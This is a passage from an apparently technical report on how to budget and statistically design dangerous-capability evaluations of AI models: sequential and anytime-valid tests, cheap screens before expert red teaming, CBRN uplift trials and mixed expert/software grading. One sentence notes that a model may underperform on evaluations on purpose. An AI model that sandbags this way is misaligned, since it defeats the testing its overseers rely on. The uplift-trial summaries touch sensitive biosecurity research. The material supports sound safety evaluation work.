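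For AI models, a missing prerequisite skill is often the most useful other evidence. Suppose even a capable model completes an attack only once in 100,000 attempts, but completes one necessary step 90% of the time. If an incapable model always fails that step, three failures are about 1,000 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one (a likelihood ratio of about 0.001). The failures are strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, though they don't prove that the attack's success rate is below one in 100,000. This method works only while models haven't mastered the step and attackers can't get help with it elsewhere.

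A developer can also release the model to a limited group of monitored users, which can supply 300,000 real conversations quickly and at little extra cost. This is a good way to look for rare misbehaviour that the developer can correct, but a poor way to find out whether the model will help someone start an epidemic.

### When to pay for a better test

A planner can check whether ordinary trials are worth buying before running any. If the developer would add safeguards without a test, the most that testing can save is K(1 − π), the expected cost of unnecessary safeguards. When only a dangerous model can give a dangerous result, the number of clean trials needed to change the decision is

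$$n^* = \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{q}$$

The planner should stop buying trials, or not start, if their total price c × n\* exceeds K(1 − π) or if testers can't write n\* independent prompts. Partway through a test, the planner should use the updated probability and count only the trials still needed, because stopping won't recover the money already spent.

Suppose π is 10%, K is $4 million and S is $10 billion, and each $10 prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of revealing a dangerous model. Then τ is 0.0036, and the developer needs about 563,000 clean prompts, which cost $5.6 million. Testing can save at most $3.6 million, so no number of prompts is worth buying. If each prompt cost one cent, the same test would cost $5,600, and the main difficulty would be writing enough independent prompts.

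Suppose a $50,000 expert campaign would detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and never give a false alarm. Six campaigns would cost $300,000 and reduce the expected loss from $4 million to about $0.46 million. Designing the campaign and running it on positive controls would therefore be worth up to about $3.2 million. If incapable models also gave a dangerous result in 10% of campaigns, and any dangerous result led to safeguards, that limit would fall to about $1.6 million.

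If the developer would release the model without safeguards anyway, the first trial is worth about πq(S − K), and each further trial after a clean result is worth slightly less. With π at 1%, S at $100 million, K at $4 million and q at one in 100,000, the first trial is worth about $9.60, slightly less than the $10 it costs.

When neither more trials nor a better test is worth the money, the developer should keep its default decision, so even a very severe category may receive no trials.

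## Stop tests early and move what is saved

A tester who fixes the number of trials in advance will often pay for trials that can't change the decision. Stopping earlier frees money for other categories, but the tester has to choose the stopping rule before seeing the results, and ordinary significance tests don't account for early stopping.

### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

Suppose a model gives dangerous results in exactly 5% of trials. A tester who runs 59 trials has just under a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous results and wrongly concluding that the rate is below 5%. Now suppose the tester adds trials whenever the results don't support that conclusion. The tester can reach it with at most one dangerous result in 93 trials, two in 124, or three in 153. Each of the four checks has an error rate of about 5% on its own, but the chance that at least one of them leads to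 the wrong conclusion is 10.6%. More extensions would raise it further.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) simulated 10,000 comparisons between two equally good systems. After each batch of results, the simulated tester calculated an ordinary 95% interval and stopped if it showed that the first system was better. The tester reached this wrong conclusion in 16.38% of the comparisons, whereas a single planned check would have done so 2.5% of the time.

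If a single dangerous result is enough to make the developer add safeguards, the tester can stop at the first one without any correction, because later trials can't reverse the decision. In the first worked example, this cuts the average test of a model past the threshold from ten trials to about 4.5. But the prior probability that the model was past the threshold was only 10%, so the expected saving is about half a trial, or $11,000 out of $200,000. When danger is unlikely, most of the savings have to come from sooner ending tests that show no dangerous results.

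### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, for quality control in manufacturing. The tester chooses two rates to tell apart and keeps a running total of the evidence. Suppose 1% is acceptable and 5% is dangerous. Each trial adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the total:

$$\text{clean: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx -0.041 \qquad\qquad \text{dangerous: } \ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

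The test ends when the total reaches an upper or lower boundary. The boundaries depend on α, the chance of calling a 1% model dangerous, and β, the chance of clearing a 5% model. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary, with a likelihood ratio of A or more, is at least A times as probable at a rate of 5% as at 1%. Together these sequences have probability 1 − β at the higher rate and α at the lower one, so 1 − β is at least Aα. The tester therefore sets A to (1 − β)/α. The same argument gives β/(1 − α) for the lower boundary. With both error rates at 5%, these ratios are 19 and 1/19, and their logarithms are 2.94 and −2.94.

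| Dangerous results so far | Test ends with "dangerous" if they all come within | Test ends with "acceptable" after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 trials |
| 1 | – | 112 trials |
| 2 | 8 trials | 152 trials |
| 3 | 48 trials | 192 trials |

A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs 181 trials. Wald's test takes about 110 on average if the true rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. It takes longest, about 160 trials on average, when the true rate is near 2.5%, because the total then has no tendency to rise or fall. By chance, a test can also run well past 181. A planner should therefore set a maximum number of trials and decide in advance that the default applies if the test reaches it without a result.

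Two dangerous results in the first eight trials end the test, even if both come from one prompt template and are therefore weaker evidence than two independent results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models read financial charts, scores each independent group of related trials as a whole. A tester with several prompts per template could likewise score each template as a single unit, but would then have fewer units to count.

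Stopping early also gives a poor estimate of the rate. A test that ends with two dangerous results in eight trials has an observed rate of 25%, even if the true rate is 5%. The result is good evidence for choosing 5% over 1%, but the planner shouldn't use 25% to estimate how much harm the model could do.

A developer who has recorded π, S and K can use the required evidence, τ, in place of the lower boundary. If τ is 0.375, as in the first worked example, and the two rates are still 1% and 5%, the total reaches ln τ after 24 clean trials. The likelihood ratio of those 24 trials is the same whether the tester planned to run 24 or kept checking and stopped there. This rule therefore needs no correction for repeated checking, but it doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate, and its reliability depends on the developer's inputs.

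### Planned looks for work that comes in batches

Wald's test assumes that the tester can stop after any trial. Expert sessions and uplift trials rarely allow this, because participants come in groups booked weeks ahead. A group-sequential design allows a few planned looks at the data and divides the permitted error among them.

The simplest way is to divide the error equally. In the four-check example, each check would get 1.25% instead of 5%, and the first would need 86 clean trials instead of 59. This is stricter than necessary, because each check includes the data from earlier checks. Hait cites two classic designs from the 1970s, by Pocock and by O'Brien and Fleming, that account for this overlap. The table shows how small the p-value must be to stop a two-sided 5% test at each of four equally spaced checks. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if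 the model made no difference.

| Look | Share of participants | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.8% | 4.3% |

The uplift trial described earlier needed about 82 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. With four looks at the data, the maximum rises to about 98 per group under Pocock's design but only 84 under O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's design is more likely to stop early. At the halfway point, it stops if the gap between the groups reaches about 22 percentage points, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires about 29.

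O'Brien and Fleming's design is probably the better choice for most uplift trials, since its interim looks add only two people per group. Pocock's makes sense if the planner expects a very large effect and urgently needs the experts elsewhere. Neither design lets the trial stop early when the model seems not to help. For that, the planner needs a second set of boundaries for showing that any uplift is below the limit that matters.

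Stopping early doesn't help if everyone takes part at the same time. The laboratory trial with 153 novices lasted eight weeks, and checking the data in week four would have shown partial progress rather than half the final results. A planner who wants the option to stop early has to recruit in waves, which makes the trial longer if it runs to the end.

### Bets that allow stopping at any moment

Testers cannot always plan when to check the results, because a developer may move the release date or a tester may lose access to the model. Anytime-valid methods keep their error rate however often the tester checks and whenever the test ends. Most of them use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, describes an e-value as a gambler's winnings from betting against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

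Suppose the hypothesis is that the model gives dangerous results at least 5% of the time. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on clean results. One possible bet multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.042 after a clean trial and by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 after a dangerous one. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so on average the gambler breaks even. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average.

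No stopping rule can make such a game profitable on average. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, stopping there would leave them with more than their $1 stake on average. So when the hypothesis is true, that chance is at most 5%. A tester who sees the money reach $20 can therefore reject the hypothesis immediately, even without having planned when to look.

The size of the bet affects how quickly a clean test ends and how well it recovers from a dangerous result.

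| Bet | Multiplier, clean | Multiplier, dangerous | Clean trials to reach $20 | Clean trials needed after one dangerous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.053 | 0 | 59 | Never reaches $20 |
| Moderate | 1.042 | 0.2 | 73 | 112 |
| Cautious | 1.032 | 0.4 | 97 | 126 |

Betting everything requires 59 clean trials, the same number as the zero-failure bound. The moderate bet uses the same likelihood ratios as Wald's example but requires one more clean trial than that example, because its target is 20 instead of 19. The gambler may change the bet between trials but must place each bet before seeing its result.

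To estimate a rate instead of testing one value, the tester can run a separate bet against every possible rate and keep the rates whose gamblers haven't reached $20. The remaining range is called a confidence sequence. The tester can watch it shrink and stop once it is narrow enough.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses confidence sequences to estimate a new model's score on a fixed set of questions. The method uses earlier models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right, then uses those predictions to choose questions and place bets. The paper compares two kinds of bet in simulations with 500 questions. Bets based on likelihood ratios usually needed fewer questions to reach a given precision when the simulation supplied the true chance of success on each question. The other kind held up better when the predictions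 were wrong.

Choosing questions at random was often about as good as using more elaborate rules, and no rule was best in every simulation. A rule that concentrates on a few questions gives the others a tiny chance of selection, which forces the bets to be small. Predictions from earlier models are also likely to be worst for a model with a new dangerous ability, so random order is a sensible default. Hsu and Shekhar warn that their simplified algorithm doesn't guarantee the stated error rate in general, so a tester who borrows code should check which version it contains.

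*CELEUS* (2026) reports larger gains from choosing questions and predicting scores. Its method reached the target precision after scoring 54% to 62% fewer answers than the comparison methods. But it first collects the model's answers to every question, so it reduces the cost of grading but not of running the model. It would suit a biology test in which experts grade long answers, but would save little on an agent task where software grades the results and most of the money goes on computation.

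A test that can be stopped at any time may need more comparisons than a fixed one. In one of Hait's simulations, system A was 7.3 points better than system B. A fixed test would have needed about 403 comparisons to detect this with 80% power, while the simplest anytime-valid test took a median of 965. The two tests offer different guarantees, so flexibility doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who knows roughly what effect to expect and can keep to a schedule will probably do better by planning in advance when to check the results.

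### One pooled test or many separate ones

Hait mainly compares tests by what the tester wants to know at the end. It simulates a test that can stop early by drawing repeatedly from existing results for two language models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. The better model led by about 10 points on average.

In the separate design, the tester keeps a confidence sequence for each subject and adds them up to judge the overall difference. In the pooled design, the tester draws questions from all the subjects in the desired proportions and keeps a single confidence sequence. With every subject weighted equally, the best separate design took a median of 30,385 comparisons to establish which model was better. The pooled design took 305, which is 99% fewer.

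The gap is so large because the separate design gives each of its 57 sequences only a 57th of the permitted error and a 57th of the data. In a simplified case with equal subjects, Hait shows that the number of comparisons rises at least in proportion to the number of subjects. By contrast, changing how the separate design divided its trials among subjects saved at most about 27%.

Hait cautions that the separate design is deliberately conservative, and that sharper methods exist for testers who want only the overall result. The 99% figure also doesn't apply to a budget covering many threat categories, because a low average can hide a high rate in one of them. Pooling makes sense within a category, where several kinds of task inform one decision. If ten kinds of network attack affect whether to restrict the same cyber functions, the tester can draw from all ten and keep a single running total.

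When tests in different categories inform separate decisions, the developer still has to divide the budget among them but doesn't have to divide the permitted error, unless someone needs a joint guarantee.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Britain's AISI has built optstop, a free tool for early stopping that works with its evaluation software, Inspect (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). After each batch of results, optstop updates a Bayesian estimate of the model's score and stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can stop repeating a single question whose result is clear, or end a whole group of questions.

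Pilditch tested optstop on three kinds of score, each at a low, middle and high level of performance. Each of the nine settings had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, or 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so the result at that point could be compared directly with the full result.

| Kind of score | Trials removed, average | Range |
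|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 73% | 59–84% |
| Ordered grades, 0 to 10 | 75% | 57–92% |
| Continuous | 95% | 93–97% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the score changed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The savings are large for so little error, but ten attempts per question is generous, and Pilditch expects leaner designs to save less. The experiment also used ordinary tests of mathematics, knowledge and writing rather than tests of dangerous capabilities, which are often scored pass or fail and often have pass rates close to 0%.

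A long run of failures makes the interval narrow, so optstop may stop testing just before a rare success. To reduce this risk, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the interval has to be less than 1 point wide instead of 5.

The main experiment never used this safeguard, because its lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. However, this simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. At the default threshold of 1%, the 2.7% estimate would not have triggered it, and the test could still have stopped at 120 trials. A tester looking for rare successes should raise the 1% threshold and set a minimum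 number of trials.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the test, which is correct if the prior and the statistical model are right. But this doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, so optstop is better for cutting wasted repeats than for certifying that a model is below a threshold.

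A stopping rule based on precision can also run too many or too few trials to settle a decision. In the earlier cyber example, about 17 trials were enough to show that a model with a 50% success rate was above its 20% pass mark. A rule that stops only when the interval is 5 points wide would require hundreds more. If the true rate is 19%, the same rule may stop before the trials show which side of the pass mark the model is on.

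### Why the order of the questions matters

The tool depends on the questions in a group being exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information about the results. A test that runs from easy to hard breaks this assumption. A model might pass the first 100 tasks almost every time, and optstop could end the group before reaching the tasks that show whether the model is past the threshold.

Shuffling the questions prevents this, but Inspect doesn't shuffle them by default. A tester can also group tasks by difficulty and decide separately when to stop testing each group. Grouping is safer for dangerous capabilities, because even a shuffled test may stop after drawing only a few of the hardest tasks.

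Changing the model partway through causes a similar problem. Developers sometimes give testers more than one pre-release version, and results from one may not apply to the next. The tester should restart the count for each new version, or use the old results only to inform the prior.

### Where to send the trials that are saved

Suppose a planner has budgeted 181 trials for each of three categories and uses Wald's test in all of them. If testing in two categories ends after 72 clean trials each, 218 trials are left over for the third. The third category can use them because Wald's test can continue until it reaches a boundary. Simply adding them to a fixed-size test after an unclear result would raise the error rate.

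When several categories are still open, the planner has to choose among them. Statisticians study this choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which each machine (or "arm") pays out at an unknown rate. In a threshold bandit, the aim is to sort the arms into those above and below a mark, rather than to find the best one. A simple rule gives the next trial to the category with the lowest value of

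$$\sqrt{n}\,\left(|\hat{p} - m| + \varepsilon\right)$$

In the formula, n is the number of trials so far, p̂ is the observed rate of dangerous results, m is the mark, and ε is a difference too small to matter. The value is low when a category has had few trials or its observed rate is close to the mark. In this invented example, the mark is 20% and ε is 5 percentage points.

| Category | Dangerous results | Distance from the mark | Value |
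|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 12 of 20 | 40 points | 2.0 |
| Phishing | 3 of 20 | 5 points | 0.45 |
| Biological design | 0 of 20 | 20 points | 1.1 |

The next trial goes to phishing. If its observed rate stays at 15%, phishing gets about 105 more trials before biological design gets another. Neyman's rule would instead favour the network attack.

The rule works badly when the marks differ a lot. A category with a mark of 1% can never be more than 1 percentage point below its mark, so it always looks unsettled and can use up the whole budget. Comparing each category's running total with its Wald boundaries avoids this.

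The least settled category can be a poor choice for more testing when money is short. Suppose 40 trials remain. One category has a total of 0 and needs 72 clean trials to clear, while another has a total of −2.5 and needs 11. All 40 trials can't clear the first category, but 11 could clear the second. So the planner also has to consider what each further trial is worth, which depends on the losses and prices as well as the evidence.

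If several categories would trigger the same safeguards, a dangerous result in any one of them is enough to trigger those safeguards, regardless of the results in the others. Hait describes related bandit methods for finding any arm with an effect. These methods put more trials where the signal looks strongest, which is nearly the opposite of concentrating on results close to the threshold.

Stopping a test early helps most when the planner has another use ready for the resource it frees. Unused computation can usually go to another category, but a virologist whose session ends early can't work on a network attack test instead.

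### Which guarantees survive

Some methods allow the tester to use earlier results to choose which category to test next. Hait proves that each category's bet remains valid if the tester chooses the category before seeing the trial's outcome, even when the choice depends on everything that has happened so far. The tester can't run a trial, look at the result and then decide which category it belongs to or whether to count it.

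| Method | When the tester may stop | If earlier results decide which category comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | At the planned number of trials | Valid if every category still gets its planned number |
| Group-sequential | At the planned looks | Valid if the number and size of the looks don't change |
| Wald's test | At a boundary | Valid |
| E-values | At any time | Valid |
| Bayesian estimate | At any time | Valid if the prior and model are right, but with no promised error rate |

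Even when the results are valid, a rule that stops testing a category after a few early failures can leave it permanently undecided. Hait's adaptive rules therefore reserve a small and shrinking share of trials for every category.

Choosing prompts within a category takes more care. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for audits in which the tester, like a red team, chooses the subgroups and the sampling plan during the audit. What such an audit can prove depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that every prompt has at most a 1% chance of a dangerous result, the tester may search for the worst prompts, and enough dangerous results will still disprove it.

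The same freedom invalidates a test meant to show that the rate is low. Suppose the hypothesis is that the average rate is at least 5%, and the tester drifts towards prompts that the model handles safely. The money can then reach $20 even though the average rate is well above 5%. *CELEUS* corrects for uneven selection by recording each question's chance of being chosen and giving more weight to those less likely to be chosen. A human red team can't state those chances, so its failures to elicit dangerous behaviour can count as evidence of safety only if its detection rate has been measured on a positive control. Its successes can still count as evidence of danger.

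## Use cheap tests to decide where expert time goes

A developer can usually buy more computation within a day but often can't find another virologist before the release date. A planner therefore has separate budgets for dollars and expert hours, and a test has to be worth the money and expert time it uses.

Expert review takes many hours. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a study in which 527 people with little relevant training planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an AI model and some without. Some participants wrote two plans, and at least four experts scored each of the roughly 700 plans. The 67 experts therefore did at least 2,800 reviews, or more than 40 each on average.

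### What an expert hour is worth

The shadow price of a scarce resource is the loss that one more unit would prevent. Suppose a developer pays virologists $150 an hour and has 200 of their hours before release. Red teaming takes 120 of those hours and lowers the expected loss by $10,000 per hour. Scoring an uplift trial takes the other 80 and lowers it by $5,000 per hour, and it could use more hours.

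A colleague then proposes that the virologists spend 40 hours checking a question set, which would lower the expected loss by $40,000. The check would cost only $6,000 in wages, but it isn't worth doing because those hours would have to come from scoring the trial, where they prevent $200,000 of losses. The shadow price of virologist time is therefore $5,000 an hour, and the developer should be willing to pay up to that much for each extra hour.

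Dollars have a shadow price too if money is short. If a test costs c dollars and h expert hours, it is worth running when

$$\text{reduction in expected loss} > \mu c + \lambda h$$

Here μ is the shadow price of a dollar and λ is the shadow price of an hour of expert time. If money isn't scarce, μ is 1. If experts have hours to spare, λ is zero and their time counts only through their wages, which are included in c.

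Each kind of expert needs a separate λ. Gupta and colleagues used 12 chemists and 12 biologists, who could not do each other's work. The radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, and 32 specialists in terrorism, crime and security worked across all four areas. An hour saved in chemistry can therefore be used for biology only if it is an hour of one of those 32 specialists' time.

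### Screen every category first

The Frontier Model Forum describes testing in steps. A developer starts with automated comparisons between models, then tests skills that experts see as bottlenecks, and simulates large parts of an attack if no bottleneck remains. In the simplest version, every category gets a cheap automated screen, and those that score above an alert level go to experts.

Suppose the model is past the threshold in three of 30 categories, and the screen flags 90% of the dangerous categories and 20% of the others. On average it flags 2.7 of the three and 5.4 of the other 27, so experts test about eight categories instead of 30. The screen misses an average of 0.3 dangerous categories.

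Experts can use the time this saves to test the flagged categories more thoroughly. If one expert campaign detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, running one campaign in each of the 30 categories misses 0.6 dangers on average. Screening first and then running two independent campaigns in each flagged category misses about 0.4, and takes 16 campaigns instead of 30.

The screen's results also help estimate the value of more expert time. After the screen, a flagged category has a 33% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one has a 1.4% chance. Suppose S is $60 million and K is $4 million in every category, and a campaign costs $50,000, takes 100 expert hours and always gives the right answer. In a flagged category, the campaign saves $2.7 million on average, because two times in three it shows that the safeguards are unnecessary. In an unflagged category, it saves about $770,000 on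 average, because it occasionally finds a danger that the screen missed.

The flagged categories should therefore come first. If the developer has just enough hours for them, another 100 hours would save about $720,000 after the campaign's cash cost, so λ is about $7,200 per hour. A campaign in each of the 30 categories would be worth its cash cost, but there aren't enough experts to run them all, so the planner needs a screen.

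### Lower the alert level where a miss costs more

If the developer will release without extra safeguards whenever the screen is clean, the screen has to provide the required evidence, τ. The planner can set the alert level at the score whose likelihood ratio equals τ. A higher S lowers τ and therefore the alert level.

The table keeps π at 10% and K at $4 million. It assumes that scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for models past the threshold and one for the rest, and that all 30 categories have the same S.

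| S | τ | Dangerous categories caught | Safe categories flagged | Sent to experts | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 0.64 | 90% | 20% | 8 | 0.3 |
| $100 million | 0.375 | 94% | 27% | 10 | 0.2 |
| $1 billion | 0.036 | 99.6% | 69% | 22 | 0.01 |
| $10 billion | 0.0036 | 99.99% | 94% | 28 | under 0.001 |

At $10 billion the screen filters out almost nothing, so the developer might as well skip it for such a category and either go straight to expert testing or keep the safeguards on.

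Developers don't know the curves for real screens, so they use rougher rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many decide in advance how much performance must increase, or how much time must pass, to trigger deeper testing. They may also deliberately send too many models on to deeper testing, because missing a danger is worse than running an extra test. An unexpectedly low score can be a reason to look closer, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

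### When the screen flags everything

Gupta and colleagues included an automated criterion that searched the model's answers for words typical of technical instructions. The alert level was 70% of the plans written with the model's help, and the criterion flagged 96% to 98% of them in each of the four areas. The trial confirmed uplift only in the radiological area. As a screen, this criterion would have sent all four areas to experts and saved none of their time.

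Raising the alert level wouldn't have helped, because the four scores were almost the same, but it can help when scores differ. Experts in the trial rated the model's instruction as expert-level for 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. All four exceeded the alert level of 10%, but only chemical and radiological would have exceeded a level of 50%. However, 50% is easy to choose after seeing the ratings, and collecting them took expert time.

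In the 30-category example, if the screen were saturated, the planner could still run about eight campaigns but would have no evidence about which categories to choose. Choosing at random would test, on average, only 0.8 of the three dangerous categories. Priors and losses are a better guide until a harder screen is ready, and the developer should treat the 22 categories without campaigns as untested.

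### What the uplift trials found

Uplift trials are among the most expensive tests a screen can trigger. Two of the recent trials took place in laboratories. Hong and colleagues ran the eight-week trial with 153 novices. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used only computer tasks, and the Amazon trial used written plans.

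| Trial | People | Time per person | With AI | Without AI | Effect and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | About three days per attempt | 3 of 5 at first attempt | 1 of 5 | Ratio 3 (about 0.5 to 20, calculated from the counts) |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 | Up to 13 hours per task | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
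| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | 6 hours, or 10 with revision | Confirmed uplift in one area of four | – | No single ratio |

METR estimated the cost of the eight-week trial at $1.9 million. Gupta and colleagues call the cost of experts a significant limitation but give no figure. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that laboratory studies can take months to plan and run.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. The figures also use different units. *LLM Novice Uplift* describes its result as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little over threefold.

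The Los Alamos result could easily be luck. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that favourable to AI would occur about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such studies can ever be large enough for formal significance tests. They recommend splitting the task into segments, having everyone attempt each segment even if they didn't complete the previous one, and recording results for each.

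The Amazon trial was far larger but had a demanding standard for uplift. A score had to improve by at least 10% of its scale and pass a significance test with a Bonferroni correction, both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. In biology, 49 people used the model from the start and 90 were in the comparison group. With groups of that size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the correction raised that threshold further. The lack of confirmed uplift in biology is therefore weak evidence against a small effect.

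The choice of experts also mattered. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with AI an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorism and security gave them 19.6%. Amazon used the lower average, which was below its 4% threshold for this supporting criterion. The higher average would have exceeded it. Dropping one of the two panels to save money may therefore change the result.

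In response to the trial, Amazon trained the model against the kinds of radiological help found in the trial and updated its content filters. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer passed the marks.

Some developers run much smaller trials. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to ten people per group. It found 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold from Claude Sonnet 4. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's new model with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. This comparison measures how much a new release adds to what attackers can already use. Reflection says the result was not statistically significant. The company is in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

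*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate without hacking experience who used AI agents on competition problems. A case study like this can show how a novice works with the tools, but it can't measure uplift because it has only one participant and no comparison group.

### How well question sets predicted the trials

Hong and colleagues chose models for their high scores on biology question sets. One leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a virology test. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, access to similar models raised novices' scores on the same test from 5% to 28%. The models' scores were therefore a good guide to whether AI would help people answer written questions, but a poor guide to whether it would help them finish the laboratory work.

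*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues in November 2026, suggests that the novices' lack of hands-on skill was only part of the problem. It examined a step that needs no laboratory skill, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method for joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones.

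By the new count, 60 people requested materials, 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The other 31 people could not have succeeded with the fragments or method they used, though they might have failed in the laboratory even with the right ones.

An inexpensive test of that one step could have predicted many of these failures better than general virology questions did. It could also show when the trial's result is out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. A developer could test each new model on the computational steps and pay for another laboratory trial when the answers improve sharply.

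A model's scores can also overstate how much the model helps a novice. On a molecular biology test in *LLM Novice Uplift*, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%. For a screening test, overstating is safer than understating because it sends too many categories to experts rather than too few.

The trials are too few to show whether any question set catches 90% of dangerous categories, the rate the example assumed. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed how reliably simple tests predict complex abilities as an open question. Until it is answered, a planner should treat a screen's detection rate as a guess and check what happens if the true rate is much lower.

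### Combine many cheap grades with a few expert ones

Experts don't have to grade every answer in a test. In *prediction-powered inference*, software grades a large number of answers, experts grade a small random sample, and the tester uses the sample to correct the software's average:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average software grade, f, over N answers. The second is the average gap between the expert grade, y, and the software grade over n other answers that both an expert and the software have graded.

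Suppose the software marks 24% of 2,000 answers as dangerous. Of another 100 answers, it marks 22 as dangerous and experts mark 18, so the correction is −4 points and the estimate is 20%. If the software and the experts disagree on six of those 100 answers, the standard error is about 2.6 points. Experts alone would need to grade more than 200 answers to get the same standard error.

The random sample corrects a constant bias, however large. But if the software often disagrees with the experts in unpredictable ways, the method saves no expert time. With 16 disagreements instead of 6, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, slightly larger than the 3.8 points from using the 100 expert grades alone.

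Rare mistakes are more dangerous because a random sample can miss them. If the software overlooks a type of harmful answer that makes up 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 will contain no examples 37% of the time. When that happens, the correction doesn't account for the mistake and the error bars are too narrow. The correction can also be wrong if experts pick the answers that interest them, or if the tester reuses a correction from an older model.

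*Cost-optimal active evaluation* also works out how many grades of each kind to buy and which answers the experts should see. Let ρ be the correlation between the two kinds of grade and σ² the variance of the expert grades. If the tester scales the software grades to fit the expert ones as closely as possible, and the software grades the experts' sample as part of the N, the variance of the estimate is

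$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

Minimising the total cost for a given variance gives the best ratio:

$$\frac{N}{n} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{price of an expert grade}}{\text{price of a software grade}}}$$

If an expert grade costs $100, a software grade costs $0.10 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the tester should buy about 42 software grades for each expert grade. That costs 61% less than using experts alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the saving is only 22%. The price of an expert grade should include the shadow price of the expert's time. Including it makes software grades more attractive but no more accurate.

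Experts can also spend more of their time on answers where the software is unsure. The tester must then give more weight to answers that were less likely to be chosen, as *CELEUS* does. Hsu and Shekhar describe an earlier method of this kind whose intervals stay valid even when the predictions are wrong, though the estimate takes longer to become precise if the predictions are poor. *CELEUS* more than halved the number of answers to grade, but random selection is safer when a new model may fail in new ways.

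These methods can reduce the time spent scoring participants' work in an uplift trial, but not the number of participants it needs. Gupta and colleagues suggest having AI systems score plans first and experts check the scores, once this approach has been carefully compared with fully human scoring.

### Count the cost of building a test

If a test costs F to build and r to run on each model, and stays useful for m models, its total cost per model is F/m + r. The virology question set that METR priced at $0.4 million costs $20,000 per model to build if it stays useful for 20 models, but $200,000 if it saturates after two. Once a developer has built the test, only the running cost should affect whether to use it again.

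Shadow prices can justify building tests that look too expensive. METR put the cost of a broader biology question set at $2.9 million, or $725,000 per model if it can be used on four models. In the screening example, an expert campaign costs $50,000 in cash and uses 100 hours at a shadow price of $7,200 each, for a total of about $770,000. If running the question set costs little, it would pay for itself by replacing one such campaign per model, but it would have to replace more than 14 per model if we counted only the campaign's cash cost.

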